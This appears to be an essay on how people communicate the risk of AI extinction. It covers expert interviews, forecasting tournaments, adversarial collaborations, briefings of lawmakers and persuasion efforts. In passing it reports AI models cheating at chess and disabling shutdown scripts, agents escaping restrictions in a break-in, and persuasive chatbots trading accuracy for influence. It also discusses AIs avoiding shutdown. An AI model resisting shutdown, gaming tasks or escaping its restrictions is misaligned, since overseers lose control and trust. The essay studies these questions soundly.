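Even if Marta knows nothing about machine learning, she can ask him why he thinks success is so unlikely. If she accepts everything else but puts the chance of success at 50%, her own figure should be 45%. They now disagree only about the chance of success, and they know what evidence would bear on it. With the original sentence, she could only have said that she didn't believe him.

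### Whether the passage is too long or too hesitant

The passage has about 225 words, which take a minute and a half to say aloud. That suits a library talk or a dinner with a senator, but it is too long for a placard, and a radio producer would cut it. The speaker needs a shorter version, such as "I think there's about a 60% chance that AI kills everyone this century. Many experts would say 5%, and I'd like to explain why I'm higher." This takes ten seconds. It leaves out his reasons, but it includes his estimate and the disagreement of others, and it leaves an interviewer with an obvious next question. The range on the BBC website was only four words long, so brevity is a poor reason to leave out every sign of uncertainty.

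Admitting doubt is different from being vague, and the charge of hesitancy confuses the two. "AI may pose some serious risks" sounds hesitant and commits the speaker to almost nothing. The passage is at least as blunt as Soares asks speakers to be, and it expresses its doubt in numbers. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, uncertainty expressed this way hardly affected trust in the source. Those experiments concerned official statistics, though, and the BBC's readers already trusted the statisticians. People might respond less favourably to an activist who gives a range of 40% to 80%.

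Parts of the passage will probably make listeners less likely to agree with him. The experiment on disputed claims suggests that mentioning expert critics will make some listeners trust him less, and Koetke's last study suggests that admitting the limits of his evidence will make them believe him less. Leaving out the critics and the limits would avoid these effects only for the evening, because LeCun's view is easy to find. When Marta comes across it, she will have to decide whether the speaker didn't know about it or chose not to tell her.

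A hostile editor could also cut the passage down to "Nobody has measured this. It's my judgement." The shorter version is harder to misuse this way because the estimate and the disagreement are in consecutive sentences. Nobody appears to have tested the original sentence, the short version and the full passage on randomly chosen groups, so a campaigner who is sure the five-word version works best is relying on instinct.

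## Long exchanges with researchers, forecasters and lawmakers

Marta can ask a speaker one or two questions before the library closes. AI researchers, forecasters and legislators have the knowledge to find a weak step in the speaker's argument, the hours to discuss the argument, or the power to act on it. Several people have tried long or repeated discussions with these groups.

### Conversations with AI researchers

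While he was a master's and then a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, Marius Hobbhahn talked to between 100 and 200 academics about AI safety, most of them doctoral students. His count includes short chats, talks and poster discussions. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he reports that people were more open than he had expected but disliked alarmism, and took him less seriously when he began with extinction. He sympathised, because he is sceptical himself when somebody says that nuclear power plants will end civilisation and he cannot see how.

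Technical problems drew more interest. He asked people to consider how good the language model GPT-3 already was, what a similar system might do in ten years, and what could go wrong if nobody understood it. Most found deliberate misuse, such as state surveillance, more plausible than unintended harm. After some discussion, they usually agreed that unintended harm was less crazy than it had sounded.

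Hobbhahn at first tried to convince academics to work on AI safety, so most conversations felt like failures, and he took criticism less seriously because he assumed he was right. Later he tried only to explain why some people worked on it. He thinks people who sense that someone wants to convert them react as they would to a stranger selling fake handbags. Even people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed their research. Some just described it differently to make it sound like safety work, which he finds understandable in students who need publications.

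Hobbhahn's account is useful testimony from a careful observer, but it is weak evidence about which approach works. He judged people's interest himself, and people chatting at a poster have good reason to be polite. He also didn't randomly assign who heard about extinction and who heard about a technical problem. He says the conversations became easier over the years, and suggests this may be because his pitch improved, he became more senior, AI became more impressive, or he lowered his standards. If he talked about extinction more in the early years, any of these changes could make the technical approach look better than it was. He also notes that his impression of professors as more dismissive than students comes from a handful of conversations.

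Hobbhahn's advice also conflicts with that of Nate Soares, who wants people to name the danger they actually fear. A doctoral student who hears only about technical problems and later learns that the speaker expects a catastrophe may wonder what else the speaker left out. Hobbhahn did discuss extinction when people asked.

Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, was more systematic. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. According to the project's *Interviews* page, 92 of them came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates therefore didn't hear only from people who walk up to a poster, though those who agreed to an interview may still have been unusually curious. Gates also published transcripts from the 83 who gave permission, so readers don't have to rely on the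 interviewer's memory.

Gates contacted the researchers again five to six months later. According to *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers*, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is impressive for one conversation, but the effect could have been to make some of them more sceptical, and the study had no comparison group interviewed about another topic. Gates then tried to predict which conversations have lasting effects, using information such as demographics. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates calls this a "messy process" and says they gave up on publishing the working.

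Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests why the same explanation might persuade one researcher but not another. The experts broadly divided into those who see AI as a tool that people can control, an intuition Hobbhahn often met, and those who see it as an agent that may escape control. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. An expert who sees AI as a tool and has never met this idea may think a warning about machines that resist shutdown sounds like science fiction.

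The experts who knew least about such concepts were also the least concerned, but the survey cannot show whether learning them would have changed anybody's mind. To find out, someone would have to spend weeks explaining the arguments to capable sceptics and see whether they changed their minds. Researchers had already done something close to this with forecasters.

### Four months of argument for prizes

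From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were experts, mainly on particular dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants made forecasts, explained them in writing, and revised them in teams over four stages.

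Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that it could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100. It instead asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. It also gave prizes for good written explanations. The first reward is flawed because it favours people who know their colleagues' opinions. Superforecasters did better than experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small social group.

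| What AI might cause by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| The death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 0.38% | 3% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when decades would pass before a result could embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated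 how worried others were. However, someone who sincerely believes the danger is several decades away would also make extreme forecasts only for the distant future.

The format may be partly to blame. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the reasoning had faded. Their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another participant wanted calls instead of comment threads, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. One reader gave the dropout rate as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

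The numbers may also be less reliable than they seem. Another commenter noticed that members of the public surveyed by the institute gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the result had surprised its researchers too, but that they expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected.

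The two groups disagreed about the danger but had similar priorities. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction below 1%, but an expert would have been wrong to infer that they were complacent about AI.

### Eight weeks with the other side

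When the institute published the results in July 2023, some readers thought the tournament had not given the case for AI risk a fair hearing. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months, spent discussing dozens of other questions as well, was too little time to absorb them. By then the institute had already run a second project, an adversarial collaboration, that helps test this complaint. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

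In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe bringing together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI in April and May 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons. The concerned participants were AI-safety researchers and other researchers with knowledge of AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project, had recommended some of them.

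The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions that might settle their disagreement. Moderators joined most calls and stepped in when forum discussions became combative. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with AI-risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

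Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The narrow definition covered extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for at least a million years.

| Estimate | Sceptics before | Sceptics after | Concerned before | Concerned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
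| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed from about 25 points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned side came down. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, mostly for reasons other than the sceptics' arguments. Three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which happened just before the project began. A fourth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that did not meet the definition of catastrophe, so that lower estimate gives little reassurance. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typing error.

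The two sides seemed to understand each other. In a survey at the end, both groups gave similar lists of the best arguments for each position. Concerned participants could explain that killing everybody is very hard and that arguments for AI risk rest on long chains of theory. Sceptics could explain why controlling AI is a difficult technical problem and why companies have incentives to be careless, and several also knew about instrumental convergence. By this measure, the sceptics had acquired the familiarity that Field's least concerned experts lacked, but their estimate of the risk stayed at about one in a thousand.

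That is fairly strong evidence against the idea that sceptics only need a good explanation. It is weaker evidence about sceptics in general, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who had already kept their views throughout a tournament. The researchers themselves also compared the lists, and some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them. Most people got on well despite disagreeing. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were not.

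### What they found they disagreed about

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's estimate. They wanted questions whose answers would be known by 2030. They collected about 250 ideas with the institute's staff and made forecasts on the best 33.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a crux that is about as informative as the better ones they found. A concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some event by 2030. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it does not, she will raise it to 29.7%. Her two possible future estimates have to average out to her present one:

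0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

If she expected the answer to lower her estimate on balance, she should have lowered it already. The same rule limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise it above 1%, because her average expected estimate would then exceed 0.1%. When two people are far apart, each has to think it unlikely that she will see evidence that would bring her to the other's view.

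One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make sceptics more worried, while its absence after years of progress would somewhat reassure concerned participants. A typical pair whose estimates were 22.7 points apart expected the answer to narrow the gap only to 21.5 points, a reduction of about 5%.

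Participants agreed about much more when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned participants' median |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI exceed people's mental performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| Will AI kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100? | 1% | 32% |
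| Will AI cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable within 1,000 years? | 30% | 40% |
| When will AI replace humans as the main force that decides the future? | 2450 | 2045 |

*The questions are paraphrases.*

These sceptics thought powerful AI was possible, but they expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and thought people would have centuries to respond. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Several sceptics disliked their label. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing most people was 1% or 25%.

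They also differed over how far to trust an argument with many steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five things must all happen for AI to cause extinction. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, given the earlier ones, puts the risk at 33%, while someone who gives each a 30% chance puts it at 0.24%. They might have an ordinary, civil disagreement about each step and still end up more than a hundredfold apart. The concerned side replied that survival also requires many things to go right.

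### Why understanding did not bring agreement

Hearing each other's reasons did not resolve the disagreement between the two sides. A sceptic can understand every step of an argument and still think that arguments of that type have a poor record. Eight weeks of discussion about AI could not show her how reliable such arguments are, because she judges that from her experience of other subjects. But a discussion can show both people that they differ over how far to trust these arguments, which is useful to know before they spend another month discussing computing power.

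Evidence may not settle the disagreement either, because people interpret events according to what they already expect. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that, when asked about an AI resisting shutdown, a concerned participant would imagine a system defying a government, while a sceptic would imagine something harmless that met the wording of the question. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 could divide them in the same way, since concerned participants might see agents escaping their restrictions as confirming the theory, while sceptics might see a badly secured test. The institute does not appear to have asked the participants about it.

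Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because respected peers would change their minds only if something surprising had come to light. Conformity could also explain it, and if everyone is waiting for everyone else, a group may not change its view for a long time.

Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have had mixed results too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds.

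According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems achieved it in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

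The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so a campaigner could not fairly use these figures to argue that the worried experts were right all along. People's accuracy also had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. A correct prediction of the Olympiad result is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about extinction. More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030.

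### Researchers who study present harms

Researchers who study the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and exploited workers, have often been on worse terms with those who study extinction risk than these sceptics were with their opponents, even though both groups of researchers think companies are releasing AI carelessly.

The quarrel became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Its first footnote cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored actual harm to workers, the taking of people's data, and the concentration of power in a few companies. In their view, the letter used their work to support a cause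 that distracted from it. They also objected that talk of powerful "digital minds" makes AI products sound more impressive than they are, which helps the companies they wanted to hold responsible.

Researchers concerned about extinction complain that critics discuss their funders, their subculture and their taste in fiction more than their arguments. Some also think it unfair to call a danger a distraction before showing that it is unlikely, since a real threat to everyone's life would deserve attention even if other problems did too. Field observes that online arguments about existential risk have turned tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". These researchers and their critics can both have fair complaints, because a person may have a good argument about extinction and still have ignored the people who were studying AI's harms before him.

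Attempts at cooperation began well before the letter. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the two kinds of problem are connected, so work on one often helps with the other. In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrowed a legal scholar's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. For example, someone worried about bias and someone worried about extinction could both want companies to let outsiders inspect their systems, without either having to persuade the other. The sceptic who wanted the same policy at 1% and 25% made a similar point.

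This doesn't work for every policy. A rule that applies only to the few largest training runs does little to help someone who was refused a loan by a small, ordinary program. The two groups also compete for money and attention, even where they don't disagree about ideas.

Direct tests of bridge-building are hard to find. One informal attempt, on a different divide, shows how easily such a test can fail to reach the people it is meant for. In the Foresight Institute's *Preliminary investigations on if STEM and EA communities could benefit*, a staff member asked scientists and engineers whether they should have more contact with people who study existential risk. Only 41 of roughly 1,800 people replied. Of those, 80% said both communities could benefit, but 45% already considered themselves involved in effective altruism. The staff member also interviewed about 20 risk researchers and admits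 that the questions may have led them to agree. Three of these researchers warned that badly run meetings could widen the gap if technologists took concern about risk for an attempt to hold back progress.

By 2026 some of the grounds for the quarrel had weakened. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi had found no consistent sign that headlines about extinction make people care less about present harms. The break-in at Hugging Face was both a present harm and a loss of control, so it fits the concerns of both camps. Scripts such as the one Engagious tested now put jobs, children and catastrophe into a single case for regulation. But these changes in evidence and campaigning do not show that the researchers trust each other more, which nobody seems to have measured.

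### Briefing lawmakers

Legislators have less time than forecasters but more power. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, began briefing them in late 2024. In May 2025, Leticia García Martínez described lessons from her first 70 or so briefings. After doubling that number, she published an update, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, in which she remarks that she had not learned twice as much.

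ControlAI began in the UK with no supporters in parliament. Once it had some, it used their support to win meetings in other countries. It explains that in Canada, Germany and the United States it could open by saying that dozens of British lawmakers from different parties already recognised the risk of extinction from AI as a national security threat. Members of the public also help. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that the organisation's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in the UK, who have sent over 10,000 emails.

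In the meetings, ControlAI's staff explain the danger of extinction from superintelligence "without mincing words", according to its *2025 Impact report*, and propose policies to prevent it. They also discuss China and ask lawmakers to publicly recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. In the United States, citizens' messages go further and ask for a law against developing superintelligence. By its own count, ControlAI has helped people send over 195,000 of these messages.

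ControlAI says that in just over a year it briefed over 200 parliamentarians, and that more than 110 UK lawmakers joined its coalition. It also claims credit for two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament. In March 2026, 11 members of the House of Commons from three parties proposed an amendment that would let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. At least two of the 11 had signed ControlAI's statement. The House had not considered the amendment when *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* was published.

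This is a striking record of access for a small organisation working on an unfamiliar subject, but the effect of the briefings is less clear. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who decline. AI was also in the news throughout, so some of the 110 might have signed a similar statement after reading a newspaper. Dividing 110 by 200 doesn't give a success rate, because the 200 include people outside the UK. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea lists two people from ControlAI among the witnesses at the Canadian hearings, along with others from organisations that share its concerns. Their testimony shows that the committee heard the campaign's case, but doesn't show whether it was persuaded.

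A signature is also weak evidence that a lawmaker has considered the argument. She might sign because she has weighed it, because her constituents have written to her, or because colleagues from other parties have already signed and it looks safe. Each new name strengthens the last reason without adding any evidence that the danger is real. ControlAI says it improves its briefing every week in response to the meetings. If it judges improvement by support, it may come to favour whatever wins signatures, as the chatbots did when researchers tuned them to persuade. Revising the briefing to address what lawmakers misunderstood would lead to different changes.

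ControlAI and Hobbhahn both report success, although ControlAI talks openly about extinction and Hobbhahn avoided the subject. Academics may want to know how AI could cause harm, while politicians may want to know what is at stake. Perhaps the public mood changed between 2022 and 2025, or perhaps both approaches work about as well as any polite conversation would. Neither account includes a comparison group, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

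ControlAI could create a comparison group fairly cheaply. It cannot meet every legislator at once, so it could list 200 it has not yet approached, invite 100 chosen at random this year, and leave the rest until next year. Before inviting the second group, it would compare the two groups' public statements and actions, counting legislators who declined a meeting as part of the invited group. An independent interviewer could also ask members of both groups to explain how AI might cause a catastrophe and what the best objection is.

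## Explaining the risk or recruiting for a cause

Suppose the interviewer meets a legislator who signed ControlAI's statement but cannot explain how AI might cause a catastrophe. Some people who warn about AI would say the briefing had failed, because they want consideration, which leaves her free to weigh the argument and reject it. Others would say it had succeeded, because a bill needs her vote and nobody will ask her to justify it. They are content with cause adoption, in which she takes on a movement's conclusion, priorities or identity, whether or not she weighs the reasons.

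The case for consideration is that many methods of persuasion work equally well for true and false claims, so using them does not favour the truth, and that people who join a movement because of such methods are badly placed to notice its mistakes. Communicators should therefore help people judge the argument, and accept that some will reject it. Much of this reasoning comes from effective altruists and people on related online forums, who were debating how to spread their own ideas long before AI risk became major news.

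### A question instead of an answer

An early version appears in Helen Toner's *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* (2014). Toner points out that feminism and secularism each answer a question, whereas effective altruism asks how to do the most good with the resources one has. The charities and causes it favours are only its best guesses. If newcomers think another cause matters more, members should ask them about it, and can honestly say they would like to be persuaded. She also advises against the label "effective altruist", partly because it makes people ask what they have to do to qualify.

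A speaker who took this approach to AI would ask whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and offer an estimate as a best guess. Years later, a reviewer of the essay made a similar distinction. They wanted the movement to unite around principles, such as that all people deserve moral consideration, rather than conclusions, such as that AI safety is one of the most important issues of our time.

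James Fodor replied in *Effective Altruism is an Ideology, not (just) a Question* (2019). According to Critiques of EA's podcast episode with him, *Is EA an Ideology?* (2023), he thinks the movement privileges certain questions and theories and may therefore overlook other ways of doing good. Someone who asks only how likely AI is to kill everyone likewise overlooks the questions Emily Bender and her colleagues wanted to ask, such as who profits from AI and whose data it uses.

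Toner later commented that she had meant to change how people felt and thought about effective altruism, not to define it formally. She also said she would add the methods one reader had listed, including humility and a willingness to compare all options. On that reading, her essay describes an aspiration, so it is not evidence that members want to change their minds.

### Winning by coincidence

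The first step of the argument is clearest in Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. He calls a method of winning a dispute symmetric if it works as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right. Violence, rhetoric and moving documentaries are all examples. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both hire good film-makers, the result depends on which film is better and has little to do with the truth about smoking. Alexander says that people who rely on such methods can at best "win by coincidence".

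Alexander argues that reasoned debate is asymmetric because, under good conditions, it is easier to make a strong case for something true than for something false. Two people have to talk by choice and with respect, stick to one subject, and have no audience to impress. Each also has to accept that the other might be right. He thinks most public argument falls short of this, because everyone believes they are there to teach the others.

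Suppose 100 groups each promote a claim to 100 people, and 30 of the claims are true. If every group shows a film that persuades 40 people whether or not the claim is true, the groups gain 4,000 believers, of whom 30% are right. If they instead hold careful discussions, which persuade 20 people when the claim is true and 5 when it is false, they gain only 950 believers, but 600 of them, or 63%, are right.

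Discussions also have a drawback, because a group with a true claim gets 20 believers from them and would have got 40 from its film. If its members are sure they are right, they will prefer the film, and for the same reason so will the members of the 70 groups that are wrong.

However, argument favours the truth only if listeners can tell good reasons from bad ones. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots persuaded people by supplying large amounts of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. For a listener who can't check 30 claims in 15 minutes, a factual conversation may favour the truth little more than a film does. Alexander has since suggested that on some subjects rational debate may even lead people away from the right answer.

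### What a movement loses as it spreads

Effective altruists had already seen their ideas change as they spread. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement, worried about "fidelity", meaning how accurately people pass on a message. Its example was earning to give, the idea that some people can do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating than by working for a charity. A philosopher had set this out in a 15-page paper, with conditions about who else would take the job and what skills the person would gain. Newspapers turned the idea into "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

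The Centre judged each channel by how many ideas it can carry, how much detail it allows, whether people are in a mood to change their minds, and whether the speaker gets feedback. A heated exchange on Twitter fails on all four, while a long personal conversation does well. The Centre therefore put less effort into the mass media and more into books, podcasts and meetings.

Claims about AI lose accuracy in the same way. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* (2025) describes experiments in which some AI models cheated at chess or disabled a script meant to shut them down. In a House hearing, Representative Scott Perry cited the group and said the AI had sometimes put its own goals above those of "the people that wrote the code". He kept the point that this happened only sometimes, but left out that nobody writes such a system's goals in code. A listener who thinks somebody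 does may conclude that better programmers would solve the problem.

Avoiding inaccurate channels has a drawback too. *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, whose author has advised politicians on social media, agrees that it is a poor place for detailed ideas. But if a movement stays away, other people will describe its ideas there, and strangers will form their opinion of it from those descriptions. The fidelity model's author later added that some misunderstandings matter less than others. A garbled appeal to give to good charities does little harm, but a garbled warning about AI could do more, for example if somebody hears only that the technology will be immensely powerful and decides to build it first.

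The second step of the argument concerns the people who join. In *Interpersonal Approaches for X-Risk Education*, a forum discussion about how to win allies for AI safety, one commenter feared that a clumsy public campaign would make the subject look like a concern of cranks, and that this impression would be very hard to undo. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, preferred to teach people a way of thinking before telling them about AI, because he thought people who reason badly would make no progress on the problem. He suggested starting with a Harry Potter story and a series of essays, both by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky is also one of the best-known people warning of extinction, so reading his work is not a neutral way to prepare to judge that warning.

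In 2023 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum applied these concerns to the student clubs, retreats and workshops that introduced people to AI risk. Many organisers were not experts and wanted participants to work on the problem, so they had a reason to use any argument that appealed to participants. They might, for instance, quote a survey of researchers without mentioning how widely experts disagree. Participants might skim the readings, notice they were confused, and still accept the conclusion.

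The post suggests several remedies, such as having people do the reading during the meeting, asking somebody to summarise the argument, and checking that participants can argue both for and against it. It advises organisers to invite disagreement and then argue back, and not to go into a conversation aiming to persuade. The post also gives reasons to care less about the problem. Some people may do useful work without understanding why it matters, and others may think hard, end up confused and do nothing.

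AI-safety researcher Rohin Shah has warned that bad arguments lead to false beliefs, and then to useless solutions. If Dennis, who joined a campaign without understanding the danger, thinks that machines will come to hate people, he may spend his weekends demanding friendlier chatbots. He also can't warn the campaign if it makes a mistake.

### The case for recruiting

The most urgent objection to relying on careful conversation is that there may not be time for it. MIRI (2025), the institute Nate Soares heads, says it worked mainly on technical research from 2000 until about 2022 and has since turned to raising an alarm. It also says it wants to help humanity make "smart and sober decisions", so it evidently thinks one organisation can do both. Careful conversation is very slow. Alexander notes that convincing 2% of people would have changed the result of three of the four US presidential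 elections before he wrote. That share of American adults is over five million people, and teaching them in groups of six would take roughly 900,000 sessions.

An advocate of public campaigns made the point in 2023 with a story about an engineer in prison who finds a bomb in a supply closet. The guards laugh at him, so he tries to defuse it alone and fails. The story's lesson is that he should have kept shouting. One reader objected that people who warn about AI could be wrong, while the engineer is certain to be right about the bomb. The advocate replied that the story was for readers who already think catastrophe very likely. This is fair, but it limits the story's use, because according to the case for consideration, those readers should doubt their own confidence.

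Another reason to recruit is that legislators in a democracy respond to letters, votes and organised groups. Hardly anyone can explain the science behind every law they support. Dennis trusts an accountant with his taxes, and it may be just as sensible for him to trust a campaign on AI. Campaigns also give worried people something useful to do. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right that messages about jobs mobilise people better than messages about extinction, a campaigner can reasonably talk about jobs. Campaigners can do all of this without lying. But Dennis's trust does him good only if some people in the campaign can tell when the campaign is wrong, and if it recruits only people who rely on trust as he does, it will eventually have nobody able to notice its mistakes.

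Opponents are campaigning as well. AIGSI × AISGF, the joint website of two small groups, points out that the AI industry has put hundreds of millions of dollars into super PACs, American political funds with no spending limit. Alexander himself says people should use symmetric methods, if only because the other side will, as long as they don't mistake these methods for a long-term solution. However, a contest of advertising and chatbots may suit the AI companies better than their critics. Alexander assumed that each side would win such contests about half the time, and a side with far less money should expect to do worse.

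The last argument is that explaining is never neutral, because someone has to choose the facts. When Engagious rewrote its script, it could truthfully describe either the warnings of three chief executives or the break-in at Hugging Face, and its choice seems to have changed how conservatives reacted. Even the story that Freeman and colleagues wrote to be neutral swayed its readers.

This argument is correct, but it is not enough to justify recruiting. A doctor who explains an operation also selects facts, but a patient can still tell a doctor who answers her questions from one who hides the risks. Under the rules of Blastland and colleagues, experts should include whatever people need to make up their own minds, and a speaker with strong opinions can do that.

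Recruiting is easiest to justify when a measure makes sense on many different views of the danger, as outside inspection of AI companies does, because it then matters little whether each supporter has thought it through. It is harder to justify for a drastic measure such as a permanent ban, which would be a serious mistake if the argument for it is wrong. A shortage of time is a reason to recruit quickly but also a reason for caution, because a movement that rushes and wins the wrong law may not get another chance.

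### Sixty-five sessions at Palisade

Palisade Research, the group Perry cited, studies the behaviour of AI systems and briefs officials in Washington. In 2025 it also held about 65 sessions in which its staff explained the AI situation, as they understood it, to small groups of paid participants. Some participants were locals, mostly college students, who came to the office, and others came from survey websites and joined by video call.

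The staff wanted to find out where their explanations failed. They usually had particular points to make or a metaphor to try, and often slides. Groups were small so that people could interrupt with questions and objections. Afterwards the staff revised the material and tried it on new people. After about 15 sessions they knew which ideas depended on which others, so keeping to the plan usually cleared up confusion faster than departing from it. Later presentations hardly varied. About three of the 65 sessions were follow-up meetings for especially interested groups, who could ask about anything.

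In one exercise, the staff gave participants a simple cipher to think about, then let them watch an AI model called DeepSeek r1 try one idea after another in writing until it solved the cipher. An earlier version used graduate-level mathematics, and it did not work because people could not follow the problem and thought a computer was just doing computer things. After the cipher, participants stopped objecting that AI can't really think or be creative, although a staff member suspects many would still have said so if asked. Still, participants saw the evidence for themselves instead of having to take someone's word for it.

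Forum users disagreed about whether this counts as explaining or persuading. One user, who is usually against organisations that try to persuade, approved of Palisade's approach because he thought it interviewed people, gave them information they would find useful and let them draw their own conclusions. Another thought Palisade aimed to be honest but was less hands-off than that. A Palisade staff member said the group had done some things of that kind, but that these were not its main work. They said the sessions were meant to develop videos and other material that could correct common misunderstandings on a large scale.

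One critic went further, saying that anybody who knew Palisade's opinions could roughly guess its research results, and that it chose information partly because it would move people towards the conclusions Palisade hoped for. A second member of Palisade replied that researchers who suspect that cigarettes cause cancer are also motivated to show it, and outsiders could guess what they will find, but good researchers will still report results that contradict their suspicions. This person said Palisade publishes its transcripts and code, does not think current models pose a danger of loss of control, and had failed to predict which models would cheat at chess.

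The reply is a good defence of the research, because other people can repeat an experiment. It is a weaker defence of the sessions, because their content depended on which revisions the staff kept, and the slide that clears up a confusion is not always the one that wins the most agreement. The staff say they were looking for confusions, which suggests they revised the slides to explain rather than to persuade. But they already had a view of the AI situation, and they describe learning how other people misunderstood it, not where they might be wrong themselves.

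Palisade Research is open about its political aims. It wants a better-informed public to push companies and governments towards more responsible decisions, and it plans to help draft policy proposals. It also set up test audiences for *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop, before its publication. In February 2026 Palisade Research launched a YouTube channel. Viewers can't interrupt a video, so the quality of the videos depends heavily on how well 65 small groups represented the wider public.

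### A chatbot for changing minds

The makers of a chatbot announced in October 2025 were much more open about wanting to persuade. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (Samin, 2025) takes its title from internet slang for converting somebody to a worldview. Mikhail Samin had spent some time explaining the danger of AI to strangers, from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff. He listened to their questions to find out what they were missing and then supplied it. The chatbot was meant to do the same for anyone with a browser. Visitors enter their age and profession, type a question or an objection, and get a long answer written for someone like them. In Samin's view, about a third of the answers were basically perfect.

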